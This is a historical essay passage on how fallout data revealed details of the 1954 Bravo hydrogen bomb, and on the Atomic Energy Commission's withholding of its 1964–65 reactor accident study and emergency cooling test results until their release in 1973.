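Soviet scientists used the commission's public report to work out what the bomb had contained. In *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb*, a paper for the Soviet weapons programme, Emanuel (1955) compared the doses that the commission had published that February, from 5,000 roentgens at ten miles to 300 at 190 miles, with measurements from a small Soviet fission bomb, scaled up for yield, wind and the height of the cloud. The position of the *Lucky Dragon*, a harmless fact in itself, helped him check the wind speed. He calculated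 that if a half-megaton trigger had produced all the fallout, the dose 300 kilometres away should have been 23 times lower than the Americans reported. If all of the bomb's yield, which he put at fourteen megatons, had come from fission, the doses should have been 28 times those from the trigger alone, which was close to the reported level. He concluded that the bomb had contained a large quantity of fissile material besides the trigger.

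The commission was thus wrong if it believed that publishing doses would reveal nothing about the design. But Emanuel learned little from the doses. His method could not distinguish an all-fission bomb from one that was two-thirds fission, as Bravo was. He had also read Rotblat's article, which supplied the size of the trigger and the idea of a uranium casing, and a news report of Libby's remarks about such a casing. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage hydrogen bomb three months later, probably too soon for his paper to have mattered.

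The more valuable secret was that the designers had strongly compressed the fusion fuel before it burned. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argue in *The H-Bomb* that debris could reveal this as well. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, told them that a competent group could infer the compression from the ratio of various isotopes in debris from the 1952 test. They found that British scientists had learned the key to the design by analysing debris that the United States had given them from the 1955 Soviet test. For the Soviet programme they offer only a plausible case, based on Bethe's judgement and the three years between the two countries' tests. But Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, both thought that the Soviets would learn from the 1952 test, and had urged delaying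 it.

But a government that could collect debris from the air or sea did not need the commission's analysis of the ash, whereas the doctors needed it until Kimura's laboratory finished its own analysis.

### Lapp's estimates and the commission's

Ralph Lapp, an American physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, published estimates in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of how much land the fallout from such a bomb would endanger. Late in 1954 he estimated that a fifteen-megaton bomb exploded near the ground would give everyone in a 4,000-square-mile area a "serious to lethal dose" in the first day, according to Time's *How Fatal Is the Fall-Out*. Fifty such bombs could cover the whole north-eastern United States with fallout.

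In February 1955 he raised the figure to about 10,000 square miles, in an ellipse stretching downwind. He calculated that 28 bombs could make the industrial heartland, home to 50 million people, uninhabitable. About a week after his article appeared, the commission released its own figure of 7,000 square miles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955) compared the two figures and pointed out that he had used only unclassified information.

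The three areas are based on slightly different measures. Lapp's first figure covered doses in a single day, whereas the commission assumed 36 hours in the open. Near the edge of the commission's area, the fallout would have threatened the lives of only 5 to 10% of people. Inside that area, Strauss reported a belt about 140 miles long and up to 20 miles wide where it would have threatened nearly everyone's life. An ellipse of those dimensions covers about 2,200 square miles. Lapp's first estimate is between the sizes of the commission's two zones, and his second is about 40% above the larger one. The commission had to calculate part of its map, because the fallout had missed the rafts set out to measure it and officials had readings from only 25 points on five atolls. Lapp's estimates were close enough for planning civil defence, and he made them without the secret data.

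### The dispute over distant fallout

After February 1955, nobody could seriously dispute the danger close to the explosion. The argument moved to the thin fallout that winds carried around the world, about which the commission's scientists had a respectable case. The commission estimated the average American's dose from all tests at a hundredth of what a person receives from natural sources by the end of their reproductive years. It monitored strontium and iodine at many places and said this would give ample warning of any dangerous build-up. Scientists it paid to measure strontium-90 in human bone reported in 1957 that the world average was about one ten-thousandth of the limit for radiation workers. Libby, the commissioner who most often made the case, conceded some risk but thought it extremely small compared with others that people accept every day.

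In June 1956, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported findings that supported both sides. It found that fallout had exposed Americans to much less radiation than either natural sources or medical X-rays. It also held that any dose to the reproductive cells causes harmful mutations in proportion to its size.

In May 1957 a Joint Committee panel under Chet Holifield opened hearings at which the main dispute was whether the same was true of cancer. Many specialists thought there might be a threshold, a dose below which radiation caused no leukaemia or bone cancer. Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, had just published evidence against a threshold for leukaemia. He used the records of atomic bomb survivors, radiologists and patients treated with X-rays to estimate about two extra cases a year for every million people exposed to one rad.

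By Lewis's figure, a dose of a tenth of a rad to each of 165 million Americans would cause about 33 cases of leukaemia a year. The disease was then killing more than 10,000 Americans annually, so no one could have picked out the extra cases. Libby could truthfully call the risk to any one person tiny even though the tests might be killing people, as his critics said. They disagreed partly about biology and partly about whether a government may impose a small risk on everyone, including people in countries that had no say.

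The physical data were unsettled too. Libby had assumed that debris stayed in the stratosphere for many years, losing much of its radioactivity, and then came down fairly evenly over the globe. By 1959 measurements showed that it was falling sooner, and more heavily over the northern temperate zone, where most Americans, Europeans and Russians lived. Children were also taking up more strontium than adults because their bones were growing. The dose to an average person was still not large, but these corrections showed that the commission had been too confident. Holifield had already complained after the 1957 hearings that its party line was to play down the hazard.

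### A petition, baby teeth and the test ban

By August 1955, 30 million people in Japan, more than a third of the population, had signed petitions against nuclear weapons. American scientists organised later, in May 1957, when the chemist Linus Pauling drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop the tests. It argued that each added amount of radiation damaged human health and heredity. About 2,000 American scientists signed it within weeks, and in January 1958 Pauling presented the United Nations with more than 9,000 signatures from over forty countries. Many of the signers had no expertise in radiation, and the appeal treated the disputed effects of small doses as settled, so it was evidence of scientists' opinion rather than of the hazard.

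The Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other residents of St. Louis, set out to measure strontium-90 in children's teeth. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so a child's body builds some of it into growing teeth. The crowns of the first teeth form before birth and in the first year or so of life, and they keep the strontium they absorb. A tooth that falls out at seven therefore contains strontium from the diet of seven years earlier. From December 1958 the committee asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth with a card giving the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy, and whether the child had been breast-fed or bottle-fed. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey, and the city's universities helped run it. Because one tooth held too little strontium-90 to measure well, the laboratory pooled teeth from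 children of similar age who had been fed in similar ways.

Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, reporting that strontium-90 had risen steadily in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. Later analyses found about fifty times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. The survey eventually collected some 300,000 teeth. It established that fallout was entering children's bodies and measured how fast the amount was growing, but it did not test whether the strontium had made any of them ill.

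The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing in the autumn of 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In August 1963 all three signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy, urging Americans to support it, acknowledged that the number of children harmed by fallout might seem small compared with natural hazards, but said "it is not a statistical issue". The National Security Archive credits Bravo with helping to start the movement that led to the treaty. But the treaty came nine years after Bravo, and the governments had other motives, including fear after the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and a wish to slow the arms race.

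Fallout also made the treaty practical to enforce, because governments could detect explosions in the air from their debris without sending inspectors into each other's territory. They could not reliably detect underground tests this way, and the treaty still allowed those. The *Washington Post* had proposed a halt to hydrogen bomb tests, policed by long-range monitoring, as early as February 1955, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

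### Evidence outside the commission's control

The outside scientists who worked out what Bravo had released already had relevant experience. Rotblat and Lapp had worked on the wartime bomb project, and Kimura had analysed residues from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Okuaki notes that the occupying powers had forbidden atomic research in Japan and allowed work with radioactive isotopes only from 1950, so Japanese laboratories would have been much less prepared to analyse the ash a few years earlier.

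Outside scientists could have learned little without a sample of the fallout. The United States took the exposed islanders and servicemen to its own base, where its own doctors examined them, and the public learned their doses when officials chose to release them. But the Japanese fishermen carried the ash home to Japan, where the Atomic Energy Commission had no authority over the hospitals, chemists or newspapers.

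## Why did the commission not publish its 1964–65 reactor accident study?

Chemists could learn about the Bravo test by analyzing its ash, but there was no physical evidence to study for a reactor accident that had not happened. People outside the government relied mostly on calculations ordered by the commission to judge how bad one might be. The commission published the first set in 1957. In 1964 it asked the same laboratory to repeat the work for larger reactors. The results were worse, and the commission did not publish them.

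### The 1957 estimate and the insurance law

The first study came about because reactor owners could not buy enough insurance. Before Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, Francis McCune of General Electric warned that the industry would need the government to insure it against a catastrophe. Private insurers eventually offered up to $60 million of cover, far more than they had offered for any other hazard, but a severe accident could cost much more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million from the government. J. Samuel Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, a history of nuclear regulation in the 1960s, calls that sum rather arbitrary. The commission and the industry wanted unlimited cover, but some members of Congress refused to give plant owners a "blank check", so James Ramey, then the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested $500 million as a compromise.

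Before acting on the bill, the Joint Committee asked the commission how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. The commission passed the question to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which nine universities ran under contract. Brookhaven submitted its report, WASH-740, in March 1957. WASH-740 estimated that the worst of its three cases, a large release of radioactivity under very unfavourable conditions, could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage outside the plant.

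They thought such an accident was extremely unlikely but had too little operating experience to say how unlikely. Their educated guess was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, a 10,000-fold range.

The combined insurance of $560 million would have paid for 8% of the worst-case damage, and victims would have had to ask Congress for the rest. Walker finds that WASH-740 nevertheless had only a slight effect on the bill, which passed with little debate.

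### How the update began

The act let the commission insure only reactors that it licensed before 1 August 1967. In 1963 a New Jersey utility planning a reactor at Oyster Creek asked whether a plant with a construction permit but no operating licence by that date would qualify. The commission proposed a short amendment to make clear that it would.

This gave the coal industry a chance to challenge federal help for nuclear power, which it opposed through a lobby formed in 1959 with railways and the miners' union. In March 1964 John Saylor, a congressman from the coalfields of Pennsylvania, introduced a rival amendment to exclude plants without an operating licence. He argued that taxpayers had no reason to insure reactors if they were as safe as the nuclear industry and the commission claimed.

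At a hearing on the commission's amendment, Representative Chet Holifield, who had opposed the original act, asked almost in passing whether the commission would update the Brookhaven study before it sought an extension. Ramey, by then a commissioner, answered "Yes, sir."

Brookhaven agreed in July 1964 to do the study and promised to try to finish in three months. Kenneth Downes, a mechanical engineer who had directed the 1957 study, led a team of ten scientists. Clifford Beck, a physicist and deputy director of the commission's regulatory staff, chaired a steering committee of officials, as he had in 1957.

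The committee first met on 5 August. Its members wanted an objective report, but also wanted to avoid "over-pessimism", which might turn the public against nuclear power, and anything that looked like a "white-wash". Some expected better results than in 1957 because engineers had seven more years of experience, stronger containment buildings and new engineered safeguards, such as emergency cooling, meant to prevent an accident or limit its effects.

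### Why the results got worse

Downes set out to calculate the worst accident that nobody could rule out, or in his words "the most pessimistic ... that cannot be shown false". On 16 December he described it to the steering committee. The core of a reactor generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity would melt and collect at the base of the pressure vessel, where the temperature would pass 800°C within three hours. The engineered safeguards would fail, and a large hole would open in the containment. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

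The reactor in WASH-740 produced 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. Since a nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, the new one would produce about 3,000 megawatts of heat. As in a bomb, the amount of fission products grows with the energy released, so the larger core would make them six times as fast and could release far more of them in an accident.

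In both studies, Brookhaven assumed that the equipment meant to contain the fission products had failed. Improvements to that equipment since 1957 therefore did not lower the estimate, while the increase in reactor size raised it. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) attributes the worse figures entirely to the larger size.

A 1,000-megawatt plant was about twice as large as those then under construction, but the industry was moving towards that size. The commission's chairman, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, noted in April 1965 that a Florida utility was planning a 750-megawatt plant (*Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg*, 1989).

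| | WASH-740 (1957) | 1964–65 update |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 500 megawatts of heat | 1,000 megawatts of electricity, or about 3,000 of heat |
| Deaths | up to 3,400 | up to 45,000 in discussion; no figure in the draft |
| Injuries | up to 43,000 | no figure in the draft |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion, in a separate document for later release |

The estimate of 45,000 deaths came up while the Brookhaven scientists were working out their assumptions, and it is not a finding of the study. The scientists soon decided to leave out all figures for deaths and injuries because they considered them too doubtful and thought they would provoke a highly emotional reaction. Walker contrasts the scientists, who followed the data, with commission staff who worried about politics, but the scientists were also thinking about the public's reaction when they made this decision.

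In the table, deaths rise about thirteenfold and damage less than threefold, but Brookhaven's experts told the December meeting that the worst consequences would be 40 to 100 times those of 1957. Walker does not explain the difference. The experts may have been using another measure, or they may have revised their calculations before they wrote the damage estimate.

### The argument over assumptions

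Commission officials complained that a study that left out accident probabilities and safeguards was pointless. Their complaint had some merit, because the size of the worst accident does not by itself show whether a reactor is safe enough to build. William Cottrell, who coordinated nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, also thought Brookhaven had ignored relevant evidence. His laboratory had measured how fission products escape from a reactor, and he believed its results would greatly reduce the estimated harm.

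Downes told officials that the improvements they cited were unproven or insignificant, or might themselves fail. In December he said that he knew of no data, even from recent experiments, that would substantially reduce the estimated consequences. David Okrent, who represented the Safeguards Committee, complained that his colleagues seemed "unhappy with the catastrophic results" and secretly hoped that someone else would supply optimistic probabilities.

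Stanley Szawlewicz, who worked in the division that promoted civilian reactors, proposed that Brookhaven study "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards" instead of the worst case. The steering committee never seriously considered his proposal. The change from the 1957 method would have been obvious, and critics could have asked why the commission had made it.

The assumption about the containment soon looked more reasonable. In 1966, Wellock reports, experts reviewing two large plants realised that a molten core might have enough energy to melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment building. The officials who objected to Downes's accident scenario had treated a broken containment as a separate failure, but in a large reactor the molten core could cause it.

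### What 1,500 reactor-years could show

If the commission could show that the accident was extremely unlikely, it could weigh that against the damage estimates. Brookhaven's scientists declined to estimate the probability, saying they lacked the expertise and the data. Beck turned to the Planning Research Corporation, which was working on similar problems for the commission.

The firm had data on 1,500 reactor-years of operation in the United States (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). There had been no catastrophe in that time. Suppose that each reactor has the same chance, p, of a catastrophe in any year. The chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without one is then

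(1 − p)^1500 ≈ e^(−1500p).

The larger p is, the luckier the clean record must have been. For a 95% upper limit, p is the value at which a record this good would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−1500p) = 0.05, so 1500p = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/1,500 = 1/500.

The firm was 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year, and this standard calculation gives the same result.

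With no accidents to count, the limit of one in 500 depended only on the number of reactor-years, so it reflected how little experience anyone had. If the true chance had been one in a million, there would almost certainly still have been no accidents, and the limit would have been the same. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the industry would have needed three million reactor-years without a catastrophe, equivalent to 1,000 reactors running for 3,000 years.

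The firm's experts believed the real chance was smaller, but added that if it were as high as one in 500, there would be "serious reservations about the safety of nuclear reactors". Wellock points out that at that rate a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. His calculation uses the upper limit, not the firm's best guess. The method also treats all reactors as alike, but the 1,500 reactor-years came from various types of plant, and nobody had yet run one as large as the reactor in the study.

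A second estimate combined expert judgement with data on equipment failures and diagrams of reactor systems. Wellock gives its range as one in 100 million to one in ten quadrillion a year, so even its highest figure was 200,000 times lower than the limit from operating experience. Walker reports a less extreme figure, perhaps as low as one in a billion, from Beck's January 1965 draft on probability. The regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

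In his draft, Beck argued that accidents had become less likely since 1957 because engineers understood reactors better and had added safeguards, but he acknowledged that he could not reliably quantify the improvement. He also warned that plants had had hundreds of minor incidents in seven years. In several cases, cracks and corrosion in pressure vessels, control rods, pipes or valves could have led to a serious accident.

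### Trouble with either result

High damage figures would help people who opposed reactors. Residents had already fought proposed plants at Ravenswood in New York City and at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California, and officials expected the coal lobby to publicise the worst numbers. Szawlewicz predicted that opponents would ignore any statement about how improbable the accident was.

Low damage figures would have caused a different problem. If Brookhaven had assumed that the containment worked, it would have calculated that little radioactivity left the plant, and the commission would have struggled to explain why owners still needed $500 million of public insurance. The coal lobby was already asking why they needed it. The commission and the industry both believed that companies would not build reactors without the insurance. A worst-case estimate, or something close to it, was therefore part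 of the argument for extending the act.

The commission had already published one such estimate, WASH-740. In February 1965, delegates to a meeting of the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, said that people had quoted it "more often out of context than in" and that it had done untold harm. Wellock calls it the favourite reading of antinuclear critics, and quotes a later chairman of the commission, Dixy Lee Ray, who called it an "albatross around our necks". But Walker notes that opponents of the New York and California plants had rarely mentioned WASH-740. Utilities had also kept ordering reactors after it came out, so officials in 1965 had more reason to expect embarrassment than a halt to nuclear power.

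### From two reports to a two-page letter

At the December meeting, Beck suggested splitting the study in two. Brookhaven would first write a summary of 15 to 20 pages, acknowledging that the consequences were worse than estimated in 1957 but giving no figures. A second report, several months later, would give the data and calculations but not relate them to insurance. Beck denied that he wanted to hide anything, and he intended to publish both. But Congress could have used the summary to justify the insurance without having to look at the figures. Some of those present seemed uneasy but agreed to try it.

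Brookhaven's draft of late January 1965 followed this plan. The scientists wrote that they had found no reason to think the damage would be less than in WASH-740, and that "conceivably the damages could be substantially greater". By then they had calculated that an accident could contaminate between 10,000 and 100,000 square kilometres and cause $17 billion of damage, thirty times the available insurance, but they saved those numbers for the second report. Walker calls the draft's wording "understated to the point of being misleading".

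Beck then showed both drafts to a safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association. He asked its members whether he had missed any important data and whether to publish the results in detail or as short summaries. The committee's chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the findings meant that companies should stop building reactors. Downes, the study's director, said no. He thought they meant that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards". The public's safety would then depend on equipment whose reliability nobody could yet measure.

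The industry's representatives wanted the commission to publish only a few bland phrases. Beck thought this impossible because too many people knew about the study. On 25 February Vann wrote to him questioning the purpose of a report whose assumptions "depart so far from reality as to make the analytical results meaningless". Vann recommended that other experts review the drafts. He suggested that in the meantime the commission could tell the Joint Committee that the update was not complete, and perhaps that the consequences appeared "somewhat greater". The commission took up the idea of a brief statement but not the independent review, which would have been a reasonable response to doubts about the assumptions.

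The commissioners learned about the problem only on 17 March, when Beck described the drafts to them. They did not want to release the worst-case figures, which they feared would seriously slow the growth of nuclear power, and they were inclined to send Congress a short letter.

One commissioner, John Palfrey, changed his mind, and in a memorandum of 25 March he urged his colleagues to publish the study. Palfrey was a lawyer who had helped write an influential 1956 report for the Forum on the need for government insurance. The commission was considering reactors in cities, which made sense only if the engineered safeguards were reliable, while asking Congress to keep insuring the owners. In effect, Palfrey argued, it considered the risk small enough to impose on a large population but too great for the companies to bear. If it also held back or recast the Brookhaven reports, he wrote, "we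 will look still worse".

Palfrey's argument did not depend on whether Brookhaven's accident was realistic, because the commission could hardly use the accident to justify the insurance if it was too far-fetched to publish. According to Seaborg, the commission sent the Bureau of the Budget a bill to extend the act to August 1977 six days after Palfrey's memorandum.

On 21 April Beck told the steering committee that the commission was choosing between two versions. The "Short Form" consisted of a brief letter from Brookhaven and another from the commission. The "Long Form" included the full drafts on probability and consequences. Neither contained Brookhaven's damage figures. The commissioners rejected both and settled on a two-page letter with less information than the Short Form.

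Seaborg's journal confirms the last steps. He discussed the letter with Holifield and with John Conway of the Joint Committee's staff on Friday 11 June, and the commissioners approved it, with one revision, on 18 June. They also agreed to inform the Atomic Industrial Forum and an association of public power companies before sending it. The journal does not list Palfrey among the commissioners present that day or at the 14 June meeting, when Seaborg reported on his talk with Holifield, and it does not give a reason.

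In the letter, Seaborg told Holifield that the likelihood of a major accident was "still more remote" than in 1957 but that the consequences could be greater. He wrote that these findings "do not decrease but rather accentuate the need for Price-Anderson extension". Walker considers this an accurate, if delicate, summary of the drafts. That is fair regarding the consequences, but the statement about likelihood relied on expert judgement because the operating record was too short to show any improvement. Seaborg did not mention the limit of one in 500 or the extent of the work behind the drafts.

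Officials had strong commercial reasons to avoid a scare that month. On 16 June Seaborg wrote to President Johnson that about 20 utilities were considering large nuclear plants and that several were close to announcing orders. He forecast 5,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1970 and 70,000 by 1980. When they met the next day, Johnson proposed inviting interested utilities to the White House to urge them to start construction soon. Seaborg did not list the accident study among the topics for the meeting.

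### Keeping the study out of the press

The commission also tried to keep the existence of the drafts secret. In June Ramey, the commissioner who had promised Holifield the update, heard that reporters from the trade journal *Nucleonics* "had trapped" Brookhaven scientists into admitting that there was a study. He telephoned the editors and persuaded them not to publish anything about it.

On 23 June Beck wrote to the members of his steering committee, who had taken no part in the final decisions. He explained that it had taken "a long series of complicated maneuvers and negotiations" to produce a document acceptable to everyone responsible. He added that the update had not been completed, which was literally true because the commission had stopped work before anyone combined the drafts into a final report.

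The commission had less to fear from the coal lobby by then. That spring the two sides had informally agreed that the commission's representatives would stop attacking coal for polluting the air and the coal industry would stop attacking nuclear power on safety. Walker cannot say whether officials had the accident study in mind when they made the agreement. But at the Joint Committee's hearings that June, coal representatives mentioned the study only once, in passing. The Joint Committee unanimously recommended a ten-year extension in August, and Congress passed it by a large majority.

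The question came instead from David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against the Bodega Bay reactor. He knew about the update because Palfrey had mentioned it in a speech to the Atomic Industrial Forum in December 1964. In August 1965 he asked Palfrey for a copy, and Palfrey sent him Seaborg's letter to Holifield. Pesonen replied that this did not seem "entirely responsive" and asked when the public could see the new study. On 8 October Palfrey conceded that the commission had looked again at the 1957 estimates, but he told Pesonen that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

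The answer was true only if "report" meant a finished document. Brookhaven had written a draft on the consequences, Beck had written one on probability, and the damage estimates were ready for separate publication. Palfrey knew this, since in March he had urged his colleagues to publish the Brookhaven reports.

Ten days later Pesonen published an article in the weekly magazine *The Nation*. He described the findings of WASH-740 and the industry's objections to releasing the new results, and concluded that the commission appeared to have "abandoned or suppressed the updated report". He suggested that it had done so for public relations and to get the insurance act extended. He did not have the new figures, but he was right about the main point. When other people asked about the article, the commission repeated what Palfrey had told Pesonen.

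### Withheld but not classified

The drafts were never classified. Wellock writes that the update "was not released to the public, but it was not secret". No law restricted the drafts to people with a security clearance, so Beck could show them to industry representatives, and Ramey had to persuade the editors of *Nucleonics* to keep quiet because he could not order them to. In Walker's account, no official suggests that the figures would help a foreign government. The commission was protecting the prospects of an industry, whereas with Bravo it could at least argue that it was protecting the design of a weapon.

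Walker partly sympathizes with the officials. He finds their fear of the worst-case figures "understandable" and thinks they were probably bound to suppress them. Opponents would have used the figures to alarm people, and the commission would have struggled to explain an estimate based on so little data. He also thinks engineers lost little by not seeing the drafts.

"Bound to" seems too strong, since Palfrey had argued for publication and Beck had a fuller version ready. Walker's criticism of the commission's conduct is more convincing. The commission consulted the industry while refusing to inform the public fully, and then misled people about whether the study existed. He calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised", because the study was common knowledge among nuclear specialists and the opponents whom officials feared. If the commission had published in 1965, it would have had to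 explain why a worst case was not a forecast. After Palfrey's letter to Pesonen, it would also have to explain its denial if the drafts ever came out.

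## How did the accident study come out, and what happened to the commission?

The commission kept the drafts of the update from the public for eight years. Opponents of nuclear power asked for them, but officials refused. In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked too. He had already attacked the commission for testing hydrogen bombs on Amchitka Island in his state. Officials found it harder to dismiss a senator, even a junior one, according to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a booklet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that later took over reactor safety.

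They turned Gravel down as well, but promised him "an entirely new revision" of WASH-740, according to Wellock. In early 1971 the commission asked its regulatory staff to estimate the consequences of accidents again, this time with probabilities. The staff had about $200,000 and a few people to spare, but they also had dozens of licence applications to process, and they made no progress.

### The emergency cooling tests

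By then the commission was withholding a second set of safety findings, on emergency cooling, which floods a reactor's core with water after a pipe breaks. In 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory accepted that the containment might not survive a core melt, so emergency cooling became the public's main protection against a large release of radioactivity. Engineers had little experimental evidence that it would work. The commission had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but the project ran late, partly because officials moved money to the fast breeder reactor.

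In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests to prepare for that reactor. They heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop where commercial plants had two to four, so the water had fewer routes to the core. Nobody had expected the result, and although the tests did not prove that a real system would fail, they cast doubt on the calculations engineers used to predict how real systems would behave.

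Tests by scientists at Oak Ridge also indicated that the metal cladding around the uranium fuel could become brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Manufacturers claimed that it would survive up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). If brittle cladding shattered and the core collapsed, water could no longer circulate through the core.

Harold Price, who ran the regulatory staff, asked a group led by his technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, to review the problem. Hanauer soon learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting the Idaho project were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. The laboratory had also dismantled the test model and could not afford to reassemble it. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

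The commission told the public nothing and at first did not tell the Joint Committee either, although the law required it to. Walker describes the timing as awkward because the committee was pressing for faster licensing, opponents were already raising doubts about emergency cooling in licensing cases, and Seaborg was trying to win President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. After two committee members heard about the tests on a visit to Idaho, Seaborg hurriedly wrote to officially inform the committee's chairman, John Pastore, and the committee released the letter. On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* reported the failed tests on its front page.

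Industry executives were also annoyed. One asked how companies could explain the problem to their customers when the commission had found it and said nothing.

On 19 June the commission issued interim rules without waiting for Hanauer's group to finish. The rules required the cladding to stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) after a pipe break. Designers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing pressure would not reach the core. A few plants faced reductions in operating power of 2 to 8%, but Walker concludes that the commission hurried mainly for political reasons, to reassure licensing boards and have an answer ready for congressional hearings that opened three days later.

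### What the hearings brought out

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, replied in July. It concluded that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in an accident and called for a halt to new operating licences. In October it criticised the interim rules, arguing that their 2,300°F limit was too high and that the computer programs used to predict the cooling were "highly inadequate".

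The Union's first report contained no new information, Walker notes, and its language was more alarming than the evidence justified. But some of the government's experts privately shared the Union's doubts about the rules. William Cottrell of Oak Ridge, who had thought the 1965 accident study too pessimistic, told the commission that his researchers were not sure the temperature limit would prevent brittleness under all conditions. Some members of Hanauer's group considered the computer programs unproven and unreliable on important questions. In December 1971, a licensing board announced that it did not have enough information to let the second Indian Point reactor in New York operate.

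The commission opened general hearings in January 1972 so that it would not have to argue the same points plant by plant. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. According to Walker and Wellock, the testimony revealed that the commission's experts disagreed about the value of the interim rules and led to front-page headlines that often reflected badly on the agency.

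Opponents also accused the commission of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. Wellock reports the charge but does not say whether it was true. The charge probably sounded more believable because the commission had just tried to hide the test results.

Walker and Wellock judge that the final rule made small but important changes to the interim one, including lowering the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200°F. The critics had been right that the interim rule needed work, although the commission did not accept their view that emergency cooling would probably fail. Walker adds that participants in the debate neglected successful tests and several years of improvements, and that engineers eventually resolved the outstanding questions. He still blames the commission for turning a technical problem into "a public relations disaster" instead of admitting it and explaining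 how it planned to solve it.

### The release in 1973

By the spring of 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, was threatening to sue for the 1964–65 update. The Freedom of Information Act, in force since 1967, gave people the right to request federal records and to sue if an agency refused. Because nobody had classified the drafts, the commission could not cite national security as a reason to withhold them. Its leaders decided they had no choice but to release them.

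Other accounts differ from Wellock's. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter, credits a Freedom of Information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists with the study's release. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a post on the Union's own blog, says someone leaked the study to the Union, which then made it available.

Wellock's version is the best supported. He is the NRC's historian, and he drew on internal records, including a notebook that Tom Murley, a member of the commission's staff, kept at the time. But Wellock does not name Cherry's clients or say which law Cherry meant to use. If the Union was one of Cherry's clients, the first two accounts describe the same event. The Union could also have had a leaked copy before the official release.

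The files confirmed Pesonen's suspicions and showed how misleading Palfrey's denial had been. Their most striking number was the figure of 45,000 deaths. It was never a finding of the study, but people soon took it for one, and Nuclear Monitor was still presenting it that way in 2007.

The files also contained evidence of the commission's motives, which the *New York Times* reported on 10 November 1974. The next day Caplan (1974), who led an environmental group in Oswego, New York, summarised the article in a letter to the commission. She wrote that officials had suppressed information about accidents because publishing it would have hurt plans for reactors at Nine Mile Point, eight miles from Oswego, and at Oyster Creek. She asked for local public hearings on the Nine Mile Point licences and said that residents did not want to be "sacrificed to the needs of the power industry". Walker describes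 a slightly different motive, a worry about the whole industry rather than two plants.

Members of the Union later filed hundreds of requests for other commission papers. One member, Daniel Ford, used the papers they obtained to argue in *The Cult of the Atom* (1982) that senior officials had suppressed alarming reports and pressed the authors to keep quiet. The accident study and the cooling tests support the charge of suppression. Ford also portrays an agency that knowingly gambled with public safety, but Walker's evidence on the cooling tests is less damning. Walker found that the regulatory staff took the failures seriously and sincerely believed that cautious rules would keep the plants safe while research continued.

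### The Reactor Safety Study

The commission planned to answer the old accident figures in WASH-740, a report it had published itself, with better ones. Time wrote that WASH-740 had "probably caused more disaffection with nuclear power plants" than anything else the critics had used.

In March 1972 Hanauer recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead what became the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. By then the Joint Committee had also asked for a study. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The commission's general manager was more hopeful and expected the new report to "bury WASH-740".

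Ramey, the commissioner who had kept the 1965 drafts out of *Nucleonics*, did not want Rasmussen to estimate deaths until Rasmussen had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," Ramey said in early 1973. Another commissioner, Dixy Lee Ray, pointed out that anyone could use WASH-740 to work out the deaths anyway.

Cherry's threat strengthened Ray's side of the argument. If the public was going to read about 45,000 deaths, the commission needed to say how unlikely they were. At the end of May 1973 Rasmussen gave a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious effects on health, and one in ten billion years for a worst case with 1,400 early deaths. Ramey gave way. Rasmussen had done little of the detailed analysis by then, but in September he told the Joint Committee that he expected "fairly favorable" results.

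His team's main innovation was to combine two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Analysts use the fault trees to calculate how likely each failure is, then multiply the probabilities along each path through the event tree to get the chance of each accident.

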